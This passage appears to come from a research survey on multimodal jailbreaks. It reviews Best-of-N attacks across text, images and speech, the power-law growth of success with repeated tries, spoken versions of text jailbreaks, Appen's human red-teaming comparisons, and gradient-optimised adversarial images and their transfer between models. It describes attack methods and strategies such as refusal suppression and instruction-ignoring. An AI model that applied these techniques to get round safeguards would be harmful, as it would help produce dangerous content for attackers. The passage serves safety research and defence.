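On every model, the attack succeeded less often with images than with text. On both Gemini models, it succeeded more often with speech than with text. These differences may not be due to the modality alone, because the program also made different random changes in each one. For example, it garbled the spelling of typed requests but not of the words in images, which could explain part of the gap between text and images.

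Another experiment in the paper compared the same words in text and speech. Hughes and colleagues had a language model write prefixes, passages placed before a request to weaken the target's refusals, and collected 164 that worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash in text or speech. On Flash, these prefixes succeeded an average of 5.4% of the time when typed and 33.8% when converted to speech, and 161 of the 164 did better in speech. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the averages were 1.4% typed and 5.8% spoken. Some of the prefixes came from a search that used speech, which may have favoured speech, but the gap on Flash is large.

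The number of variations seems to matter more than which ones are used. Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in which variations worked. A successful variation, when sent again, produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. Varying the request still works much better than repeating it unchanged. After 500 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro, varied text had a success rate of 24%, 3.5 times the rate for unaltered text. Odd-looking requests probably fall outside the model's safety training, as they do in other text jailbreaks.

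Requests that took many tries on one model also tended to take many on others, and the order of difficulty was moderately similar across text, images and speech. This suggests that refusal behaviour is partly shared across the modalities, so an attacker who switches from text to images still faces some of the same safeguards.

### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with a power law,

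−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where ASR is the attack success rate after N tries and the logarithm is natural. A larger a means a lower success rate at any given N, and a larger b means that extra tries reduce the left-hand side faster. The value of b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot.

Two of the measured rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to estimate both constants. The attack succeeded on 41.2% of requests after 100 tries and 62.7% after 1,000. The negative logarithms are 0.887 and 0.467, so ten times as many tries divided the left-hand side by 1.90. This gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. At 10,000 tries, the formula becomes

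−log(ASR) = 3.2 × 10,000⁻⁰·²⁸ ≈ 0.246 (with unrounded constants),

which is a success rate of 78.2%. The measured rate was 78.0%.

Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to results from up to 1,000 tries and used them to forecast the full runs. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. They tended to be too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

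The power law is surprising because, for a single request with a fixed probability p of succeeding on each try, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests behave this way. The average chance of failure over all requests falls more slowly because a few requests have an extremely small p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. With b = 0.28, the density is about five times as high at p = 1/100,000 as at p = 1/10,000.

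Suppose a test has two requests, one with p = 5% and the other with p = 0.05%. On a single try, the average success rate is about 2.5%. After 100 tries, the easier request has almost certainly succeeded and the harder one has a 5% chance, so the average is 52%. After 10,000 tries, it is over 99%. A tester who tried each request once would correctly report that the model refuses 97.5% of the time, but that figure is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who can automate repeated tries. Hughes and colleagues estimate that running 100 variations on GPT-4o, enough for a success rate of about 50%, costs $9.

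*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that some jailbreak methods improve faster than others with repeated tries, so a method that looks weaker on one try can overtake another after many.

Forecasts far beyond the measured range are less reliable. The constants for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply about 200,000 tries for a 90% success rate and about a billion for 99%, though the second number deserves little weight. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. It also argues that the faster growth other researchers have seen at large N could come from the limited size of the test sets. That explanation fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the average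 success rate rose faster than a power law.

### Later models and defences

The percentages in the table are for models from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. In the conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. This extends the finding by a generation, but it doesn't show how well a leading model of 2026 would resist the attack.

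The text attack succeeded on 52% of requests against a model defended by circuit breaking, which retrains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers, compared with 94% for a similar Llama model without it. Against Cygnet, GraySwan's product with further undisclosed defences, the rate was 5%. It rose to 67% when the researchers rewrote the system prompt, which developers building on the model can do but ordinary users of a finished chatbot usually can't.

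*LIAR* (2024), which presents a rival attack, argues that a perplexity filter can easily stop the garbled text. Such a filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It would be less useful against the images and recordings, whose wording is normal. Output guards and monitoring for suspicious traffic could still catch all three forms of the attack.

### Reading text jailbreaks aloud

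Best-of-N attacks speech by distorting the audio. An attacker could instead write a text jailbreak and have a text-to-speech program read it aloud. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five omni-models, which take text, images and audio. They used 100 forbidden requests and three existing text attacks. PAP surrounds the request with persuasion, AutoDAN-Turbo searches automatically for strategies, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and relies heavily on formatting. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied, so the averages below are not success rates.

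| Text attack | Typed | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Plain requests scored about 0.05 whether typed or spoken. Four attacks designed for audio averaged 0.62, 0.62, 0.24 and 0.23. When read aloud, PAP beat all four and AutoDAN-Turbo roughly matched the best two, although neither was designed for speech. Typed attacks scored highest overall.

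Chen and colleagues explain the transfer by the way developers train omni-models. An audio encoder learns to turn speech into representations close to those of the same words in text, so that the language model can use what it already knows. If the representations are nearly the same, the answers should be too, including the harmful ones. They express this as a bound:

|P(unsafe answer | speech) − P(unsafe answer | text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

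Here δ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02, so the two probabilities should differ by at most √(0.02/2), or 0.10. The average scores were 0.84 typed and 0.75 spoken, a gap of 0.09. Once δ reaches 2, the bound is 1 and no longer rules anything out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

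ReNeLLM on the same model had an estimated divergence of 3.33, and its score fell from 0.62 to 0.36. Its formatting is lost when the text is read aloud. On another model, InteractiveOmni, the divergence was above 3 for all three attacks, and PAP fell from 0.83 to 0.35. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because the divergences are estimates and close representations are only a sufficient condition for transfer. Plain requests also had close representations in some cases, and the models refused them whether written or spoken, so better alignment between speech and text may transfer refusals as well as weaknesses.

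The lower scores for speech seem to come less from refusals than from the models often answering without having followed everything in the recording. About 94% of the answers to each of the three spoken attacks contained no standard refusal phrase, only slightly fewer than for the typed versions, though checking for set phrases misses some refusals.

For products that accept only speech, Chen and colleagues developed the attacks on Qwen3-Omni and played the successful ones to four other models. PAP averaged 0.71, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for two audio attacks that also need no text access. The comparison somewhat favored PAP because it used only prompts that had already scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni.

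### When the voice itself adds something

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You Hear Me* that a jailbreak worked better as speech than as text on some models. They took DeepInception, a text jailbreak that hides a request inside nested stories, and had a text-to-speech program read it neutrally and in five styles, such as authoritative or friendly. Averaged over topics, audio raised the attack's success rate on OpenAI's model by about ten percentage points.

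On that model, GPT-4o Realtime, the typed attack succeeded 42.5% of the time and neutral speech 48.1%, averaged over three sets of requests. Individual speaking styles reached between 53.6% and 56.7%, and picking the best style for each set gave 59.9%. So roughly a third of the largest gain came from turning text into speech, and most of the rest came from the delivery.

Even the gain from neutral speech over text may not be general. In a small check on GPT-4o with 20 prompts recorded by people, plain speech succeeded 45% of the time and text 50%, a difference of one prompt. With 50 prompts and a different speech program, plain speech succeeded 44% of the time and text 46%. An authoritative voice did better than text in both checks, at 55% and 54%. Without a jailbreak, however, vocal style had very little effect. When Yu and colleagues read plain forbidden requests to GPT-4o Realtime, an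 urgent voice raised the success rate only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was also more vulnerable to styled speech than to text, by between 2.5 and 13 points. Qwen2.5-Omni was less vulnerable to styled speech, with the attack success rate on the largest set of requests falling from 98.9% for text to 84.6% for speech. The model refused in only 13% of the failed speech attacks. In the rest, it stopped early, repeated itself or did both.

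### One misleading message in three channels

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) compared the channels more directly. Chen and Ghadiyaram first posted the study in April 2026 and have since extended it to newer models. Each model receives a video and a question about it, and the attacker tries to steer the model to a particular wrong answer rather than jailbreak it. Chen and Ghadiyaram put the same wrong answer in the text prompt, in speech added to the soundtrack, or in writing on the video frames. The table shows how often each model gave that answer on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions.

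| Model | No attack | Text prompt | Speech | Visible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18% | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 37% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10% | 54% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 47% | 32% | 41% |

The text prompt was the strongest channel on two models, and visible text was the strongest on the other two. Speech clearly beat the text prompt on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The results also depended heavily on the task. On MMA-Bench, where the models identify objects in videos, none of the three channels steered Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 3% of the time.

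Speech also affected a model acting as a content moderator. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B labelled only 26% of a set of harmful videos as harmful, and this fell to 8% when Chen and Ghadiyaram added a spoken sentence describing the video as safe. The model also labelled fewer harmless videos as harmful, so the sentence made it less likely to label videos as harmful in general, rather than hiding the harmful content specifically.

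### Why the results differ

In all three 2026 comparisons, text attacks beat speech attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni. The studies conflict mainly over OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues found that typed attacks worked slightly or moderately better on GPT-4o's audio version, while Yu and colleagues found that speech worked better on GPT-4o Realtime. These are different versions of the model, and the researchers used different attacks and measures. Chen and colleagues also used their speech program's default settings, while Yu and colleagues got much of their gain from choosing a speaking style.

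The strength of the original text attack probably matters too. The text version of DeepInception succeeded less than half the time on GPT-4o Realtime, so speech had plenty of room to raise the rate. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it already succeeded on nearly every request in the largest set, so speech could do little except lower the rate.

A simple way to combine these results is to treat a successful spoken jailbreak as two steps. The model has to interpret the request correctly, with probability u, and then comply with it, with probability c, so the attack succeeds with probability u × c. Speech may lower u, because the model misses words or its output breaks down, and raise c, because developers have done less safety training on speech or because the voice makes the request more persuasive. With made-up numbers, switching from text to speech might raise the success rate from 45% (1 × 0.45) to 57%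 (0.95 × 0.60) on a capable model and lower it from 95% (1 × 0.95) to 82% (0.85 × 0.97) on a weaker one.

None of these studies measured u and c separately, but several findings fit this account. Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's failures were broken output. Chen and Ghadiyaram found that misleading speech had almost no effect on PandaGPT, an older model, and attributed this to its poor speech recognition. If this account is right, models could become more exposed to spoken attacks as they get better at understanding speech, unless their safety training for speech also improves.

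A second channel can also succeed where text fails, which an average success rate doesn't show. On OpenAI's model, Yu and colleagues got their first successful jailbreaks on firearms and government topics through audio, after text had failed. On Qwen2.5-Omni, text was better overall, but audio worked on some topics where text had not, such as cheating and mental health. Some of these successes may be due to the extra tries that five styles allow. Attackers can also use several channels at once. When Chen and Ghadiyaram put the same wrong answer in both speech and visible text, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave it 83% of the time on visual questions from MMA-Bench, compared with 24% for speech alone and 50% for visible text alone.

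## A matched test of text prompts and image prompts by human red teamers

An automated attack can send thousands of random variations of a request. A person writing a jailbreak by hand will try far fewer, but can pick an image that suits the request. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), a study by Appen, a company that sells training data and model evaluation, tested whether the image helps. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with text and an image.

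### How Appen built the pairs

The scenarios covered illegal activities (167), unethical behaviour (128) and disinformation (68). Red teamers chose from six strategies and used the same one in both versions of a scenario.

| Strategy | What the prompt does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Gives the model a character or a hypothetical situation | 127 |
| Strategic framing | Claims a good purpose for the request | 62 |
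| Refusal suppression | Forbids the model to decline or add warnings | 54 |
| Ignoring instructions | Tells the model to drop its earlier instructions | 41 |
| Response priming | Supplies an opening or a pattern for the answer | 39 |
| Noise | Surrounds the request with distractions | 33 |

The other seven scenarios mostly combined strategies.

In 211 of the image versions (58%), the user types harmful text and adds a harmless image. The harmful text is typed in both versions of these pairs, so the image can only distract the model or fill in a detail. In 89 other image versions, the harmful text is inside the image, and in 63, a harmful image comes with a harmless or ambiguous caption.

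The text and image versions of a prompt aren't always equivalent. In one pair, a fan asks for a pop star's home address. The text version names her, while the image version refers to the person in the picture. A model that doesn't recognise her can't give the address, even if it wouldn't refuse the request.

Appen sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. Seventeen raters scored the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt had an image. Any score above 1 counted as a successful attack. Ford and colleagues define the success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above 1. By that measure, an answer that 5 of the 17 raters scored above 1 counts as 5/17 of a success.

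*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) reported results for the same prompts on the four models' successors. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, May 2026) added Mexican Spanish. Professional translators put the prompts into Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated 2,904 answers each, for a total of 52,272 ratings.

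### Results in English

The table uses the September 2025 ratings for the older model in each family and the May 2026 ratings for the newer one.

| Model | Text | Text and image | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 7.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% | 1.1 |
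| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 1.5 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% | 0.56 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 0.94 |

Adding an image made attacks on GPT-4o much less successful and attacks on Qwen VL Plus more successful. The success rate was 30.1% with text and 8.4% with an image for GPT-4o, and 31.9% with text and 45.4% with an image for Qwen VL Plus. The odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) with text were about 4.7 times the odds with an image for GPT-4o, and about 0.56 times for Qwen VL Plus.

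Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences in scenario difficulty and rater strictness. Its coefficients give an odds ratio of about 10.9 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Qwen VL Plus. These are further from 1 than the raw odds ratios because averaging over easy and hard scenarios pulls the raw ratios toward 1. For example, suppose text prompts succeed 90% of the time and image prompts 50% on an easy scenario, and 50% and 10% on a hard one. The odds ratio is 9 for each scenario, but the average success rates are 70% and 30%, which give an odds ratio of only 5.4.

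The average attack success rate for the four older models was 35.0% with text and 30.5% with text and an image. For the newer models, it was 28.8% and 26.7%, and only Pixtral Large showed a clear difference between the two in English. The large gap seen in GPT-4o disappeared in GPT-5 because text attacks became less successful and image attacks became more successful. A developer who had tested GPT-4o and concluded that images were the safer channel would have been wrong about GPT-5.

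GPT-4o may have refused image prompts more readily. In an appendix to the February paper, Ford and colleagues estimate that it refused outright 83% of the time with images and 40% with text. But they also estimate there that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only about 3% of the time, while their main text says Claude models refused most often. Until that contradiction is resolved, the refusal estimates are unreliable evidence of the cause.

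### How much the scoring matters

Counting every score above 1 as a success is a loose standard. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with images, 64% of the ratings that counted as successes were only "mildly harmful". If only scores of 4 and 5 count, the average success rate for the older models falls to 19.2% for text and 16.2% for images. However, on all four models, the type of prompt that succeeds more often is the same under both standards. Under the stricter one, the success rate is 15.4% with text and 3.4% with images for GPT-4o, and 16.7% and 24.3% for Qwen VL Plus.

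The choice of raters greatly affected the newer models' results. The February paper used 12 English-speaking raters and reported success rates of about 27% for GPT-5 and 19–20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The May paper used 9 of the 12, chosen so that the English and Mexican panels had similar demographics, and reported rates of about 18% and 11%. If both papers used the same answers, the three excluded raters must have judged about 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, since (12 × 26.8% − 9 × 18.2%)/3 ≈ 53%. The same calculation gives over 40% for Claude.

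The two papers therefore differ on whether safety improved. In February, Ford and colleagues reported that the attack success rate had risen by 8 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 between the two Claude models. In May, they reported a fall from 19.2% to 14.7% for OpenAI and almost no change for Claude. But the 14.7% includes Spanish results, which the 19.2% does not. In English alone, OpenAI's rate fell only to 18.1%.

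The comparison between text and images depends less on the choice of raters. With all 12 raters included, GPT-5 still had almost the same rate for both (26.2% and 27.4%), and Pixtral Large was still about 10 points more vulnerable to text.

The choice of scenarios matters more than the choice of model. In the May analysis, a scenario one standard deviation easier than average had about 5.7 times the average odds of success. The thousands of ratings come from only 363 scenarios, so a different set, such as one with fewer harmless images, could have led to a different conclusion about modality.

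All the tests were single-turn, so they left out multi-turn escalation and attackers who send an image only after text has failed. While writing the prompts, the red teamers could revise one after an older model refused it. The newer models received a fixed set, so part of any fall in attack success rates could come from prompts that were better suited to the older models.

Appen also has a commercial interest in the subject. It promotes the research on a web page, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. The May paper recommends that developers test with native-speaking red teamers and raters before release, which is the kind of work Appen sells. But Appen had expected images to make attacks more successful and reported that they didn't. It has also published the ratings and analysis code for the May paper, so other researchers can check the results.

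### What changed in Spanish

The average attack success rate was lower in Spanish than in English, falling from 28.8% to 23.1% for text prompts and from 26.7% to 22.6% for text with an image. The change varied greatly by model. With both kinds of prompt combined, the rate fell from 50.5% to 32.0% for Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5, but stayed at about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose from 31.2% to 35.6% for Qwen Omni, which replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model. A buyer who chose between those two on the English results alone would have picked the one that was more vulnerable in Spanish.

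Ford and colleagues go further, concluding that linguistic and visual failures have separate mechanisms. They report that in Spanish, role play became less effective (odds ratio 0.45) and harmful images more effective (1.58). They attribute this to developers training refusals mostly with feedback on English text, which makes models' responses to persuasion depend more on the language than their responses to images do.

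Both odds ratios are relative to another kind of attack. In English, role play's odds of success were 3.2 times those of adding noise, but in Spanish they were only 1.5 times as high, and 1.5/3.2 is about 0.45. For harmful images, the comparison is with text inside an image, and the ratio rose from 1.4 in English to 2.2 in Spanish. This ratio can rise even if harmful images succeed less often in Spanish. For example, if the success rate fell from 30% in English to 18% in Spanish for text inside images, and from 37% to 32% for harmful images, the Spanish ratio would be about 1.56 times the English one, which is almost the reported figure.

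Image prompts as a whole were less successful in Spanish on three of the four models. The exception, Qwen Omni, doesn't support the argument, because the attack success rate rose by 2.9 points with images and 5.9 points with text alone.

The figure of 1.58 for harmful images may also include prompts that had no image. The statistical model covers the text-only and image versions of each scenario. Ford and colleagues describe a term for how a scenario uses its image, but they don't describe an interaction between that term and whether the tested model received the image. The text-only versions therefore seem to have the same label as the image versions. If so, part of the 1.58 could come from the subjects of those 63 scenarios rather than from the images.

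The proposed explanation also fits poorly with the direction of the effect. If models had learned to recognise manipulation only in English, manipulation should work better in Spanish. Yong and colleagues found something similar when they translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, but Appen found that most strategies were less effective in Spanish. Models may also have had more training in English at following instructions and staying in character, which would make role play more effective in English, but nobody has tested this on Appen's prompts.

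Another possible explanation is that different people rated the answers in the two languages. Ford and colleagues correctly argue that a uniformly more lenient Mexican panel could not have reversed the order of Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. But raters can also disagree about which kinds of answer are harmful. The three excluded English speakers seem to have found Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni harmful about equally often, while the other nine found Qwen Omni harmful nearly three times as often as Claude. Translation could also affect prompts unevenly, since it may weaken a carefully worded role-play prompt without changing a photograph.

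Appen could see only the models' answers, not their internals. Ford and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they can't attribute differences in behaviour to specific features of a model's design or training. This is hard to reconcile with calling the results mechanistic evidence. A direct test would need an open-weight model, in which researchers could check whether role play and harmful images disrupt different internal activity. For now, the results support testing each combination of language and modality, but not the claim of two mechanisms.

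### Writing the request as an image

Derner and Batistič (2025) seem to contradict Appen. In *Beyond Words*, they found that presenting harmful requests as images raised the success rate, most of all in languages with less training data.

Their attack was much simpler than most of Appen's. They took requests from AttaQ, a public collection of harmful prompts, and machine-translated them from English into six other languages. The model received each request either as typed text or as an image of the same words in black letters on a white background, with no typed text. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives average success rates over three samples of 140 requests, first for typed text and then for images.

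| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1%, 5% | 11%, 4% | 2%, 3% |
| Spanish | 1%, 10% | 2%, 4% | 1%, 2% |
| German | 2%, 19% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 7% |
| Czech | 1%, 15% | 4%, 19% | 2%, 22% |
| Slovenian | 2%, 21% | 5%, 22% | 9%, 29% |
| Valencian | 1%, 32% | 3%, 6% | 5%, 16% |

In English, the three models averaged 4.7% for text prompts and 4.0% for image prompts, so the studies barely conflict there. The increases from text to images are large in Czech and Slovenian, and in Valencian on two of the models. The amount of training data can't fully explain these increases, because German has plenty and GPT-4.1 mini still went from 2% for text to 19% for images in that language.

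The two designs test different things. Derner and Batistič moved the entire request out of the typed text. Appen's red teamers did this in at most 89 scenarios, the ones with text inside the image. Derner and Batistič's typed requests also contained no jailbreak, so the models refused most of them and the success rate had little room to fall. Appen's text prompts used role play or another strategy, and many worked without an image.

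Derner and Batistič also tested a version with a jailbreak in the system prompt, and again the effect of the image depended on the language. On GPT-4.1 mini in Slovenian, the success rate was 1% with typed requests and 21% with images. On Llama 4 Scout in English, it was 21% with typed requests and 14% with images.

On GPT-4.1 mini, the refusal rate in Slovenian fell from 79% for text prompts to 54% for image prompts. Translation errors can't easily explain the gap between text and images, because both used the same machine translation. A more likely reason is mismatched generalisation, since the models had probably seen few harmful requests in Slovenian during safety training and even fewer as images.

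Derner and Batistič suggest that developers use optical character recognition to extract the words from an image and run them through the existing text filters. This should catch plain black letters on a white background if the filter works in Slovenian, but it would not catch a harmful photograph with an innocent caption.

### When the harm depends on the image

Other comparisons also give conflicting results on which channel is more dangerous. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual set of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time when the harmful content was in the text and 32.25% when it was in the image. *Text2VLM* (2025), which converts text prompts into prompts that include images, reports that LLaVA and VILA models refused fewer harmful prompts after the conversion, especially on medical subjects, though they often failed to refuse the plain text as well.

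*MSTS* (2025) reports a test closer to Appen's, with 400 prompts that combine text and an image, and a text-only equivalent of each. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the combined prompts and 2.5% of the text-only ones. One prompt showed a person and asked, "Should I hang them?" The model answered yes to the image version and no to the text-only version.

Poor understanding can also make a model look safer with images, as it can with speech. On the same test, 9.0% of MiniCPM-2.6's answers to the combined prompts were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3% of its answers to text prompts. Better image understanding could therefore prevent some unsafe answers and cause others.

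An image can also make a model less likely to comply. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) discusses how a harmful scene unrelated to the request might have this effect. A possible reason is that some safety training teaches models to refuse harmful images, although the experiments did not test this directly.

Adding an image therefore doesn't reliably make a hand-written jailbreak more likely to work. It tends to help when the image hides a request that the model would refuse as text, or when the model doesn't correctly interpret the text and image together. It can have no effect, or make the jailbreak less likely to work, when the text already contains the request and an effective jailbreak. These findings apply to images that people find or make themselves, not to images that a program has optimised against a model.

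As with speech, average success rates don't show how often image prompts work where text prompts fail. If Appen's English averages of 28.8% and 26.7% were shares of scenarios on a single model, an attacker who tried text and then an image could succeed on anywhere from 28.8% of scenarios, if the successes overlapped as much as possible, to 55.5%, if they didn't overlap at all. Researchers should be able to use Appen's published ratings to count the scenarios that worked only with an image.

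## Images optimised by gradient to jailbreak a multimodal model

Appen's red teamers used images that people had found or made. An attacker who has a multimodal model's weights can instead compute an image, adjusting the pixels until the model is likely to give a harmful answer. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, June 2023) and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) showed that this works on open-weight models.

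### How the attacker chooses the pixels

Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They then searched for an image x that would make a model as likely as possible to write those sentences:

minimise −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x),

where yᵢ is the i-th sentence. This is the adversarial-example problem again, with harmful text in place of a wrong label.

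A connector converts the image encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model uses for tokens. Every stage is differentiable, so one backward pass gives the gradient for all the pixel values. The attack program moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls back any value that exceeds the size limit, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent, and Qi and colleagues ran it for 5,000 steps.

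The search used no user requests, and the 66 sentences contained no instructions for committing a crime. Yet when the researchers placed the image before a harmful request, the model often complied, even with a request about murder. They compare the method to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a new task by optimising a prefix to its input without changing its weights. Prompt tuning can adapt a model to a whole task with only a few examples. Similarly, 66 sentences may be enough to make many kinds of harmful text more likely, which would explain why one image works for many requests. The comparison inspired the attack, but it hasn't been tested as an explanation of what happens inside the model.

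### Why pixels are easier to search than tokens

A gradient predicts the effect of very small changes. Pixel values can change by very small amounts, so an attacker can reliably use the gradient to adjust all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image at once. Replacing a token swaps its whole vector for another, often distant one, where the prediction may be wrong. Token search therefore has to run the model on each shortlisted replacement, and it changes the text one token at a time.

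An image can also produce inputs that no text can. In MiniGPT-4, one of the models in both studies, an image takes up 32 token positions. Text can fill those positions only with the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary, while an image can fill them with vectors that match no token. Qi and colleagues calculate that there are at least 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible images, compared with at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000. The larger number of possibilities gives a gradient search more ways to lower the loss, though there are far too many to search by trial and error.

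To compare text attacks with image attacks, Qi and colleagues searched for 32 tokens using the same objective and the same 66 sentences. The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search and still ended with a higher loss, even when the image search was limited to changing each pixel by at most 16/255.

Carlini and colleagues asked whether such failures show that models are safe from text attacks. They gave two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna produce toxic words, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. They then built test cases on GPT-2, an older and easier target, using brute force to confirm that each had a solution. ARCA solved 11% of these, or 31% with ten times as many tokens, and GBDA did worse. The attacks missed solutions that existed, so their low success rate on Vicuna is weak evidence that Vicuna is robust.

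Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break aligned language models. Zou and colleagues' suffix search broke Vicuna the same year. It improved on AutoPrompt, which Qi and colleagues had used for their text comparison, so the factor of 12 partly reflects how weak text search was in early 2023.

### The results in 2023

Qi and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 on 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. The table shows how often the model complied. Optimisation started from a photograph of a panda when there was a limit on how much the image could change, and from random noise when there was no limit.

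| Input before the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda photograph | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, limit 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, limit 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised image, limit 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
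| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4 was a weak target because, even with an ordinary photograph, it complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and for help with violence or crime. Allowing larger changes to the image didn't always help the attacker, but the test used only 40 requests in four categories, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

LLaVA, built on a version of Llama 2 with much more safety training, produced toxic text less often before the attack but was still vulnerable to it. Qi and colleagues gave it 1,225 text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. An image optimised against the model raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

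Carlini and colleagues reported a success rate of 100% on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Their standard was easier to meet, because they counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a chosen toxic phrase. They started from images of random noise and allowed changes of any size, but small ones were enough. On one version of MiniGPT-4, the changes had an average Euclidean length of 2.51. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than 2/255.

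The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average changes it reports (0.86 for LLaVA and 2.51 to 3.91 for the others) support a factor of about 3 to 4.5.

### Trying the images on other models

If the target model's weights are secret, an attacker has to optimise the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and rely on the attack transferring to the target.

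Qi and colleagues found some transfer among their three models. An image optimised on InstructBLIP raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.8% to 52.4% on MiniGPT-4, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2% to 20.6% on LLaVA. These figures may overstate how well the attack transfers, because the researchers reported the most successful of several images for each pair of models. A toxic continuation is also much less serious than useful help with a crime.

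Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested for that more serious kind of transfer in over 40 open vision-language models, 18 of them new. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

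They found transfer only between models that were nearly the same:

- Three models started from the same weights as the attacked one but trained on additional data. The image raised their harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
- Later versions of the attacked model, saved as its training continued, became steadily less vulnerable. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.
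- Images built on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack. The exception was a target whose developers had trained the connector separately before training it together with the language model. No image transferred to that one.

The exception suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes visual information to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because images give the attacker too much freedom. Jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one, so the extra models seem to have constrained the image little, and the search could settle on patterns that work only on those eight. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods.

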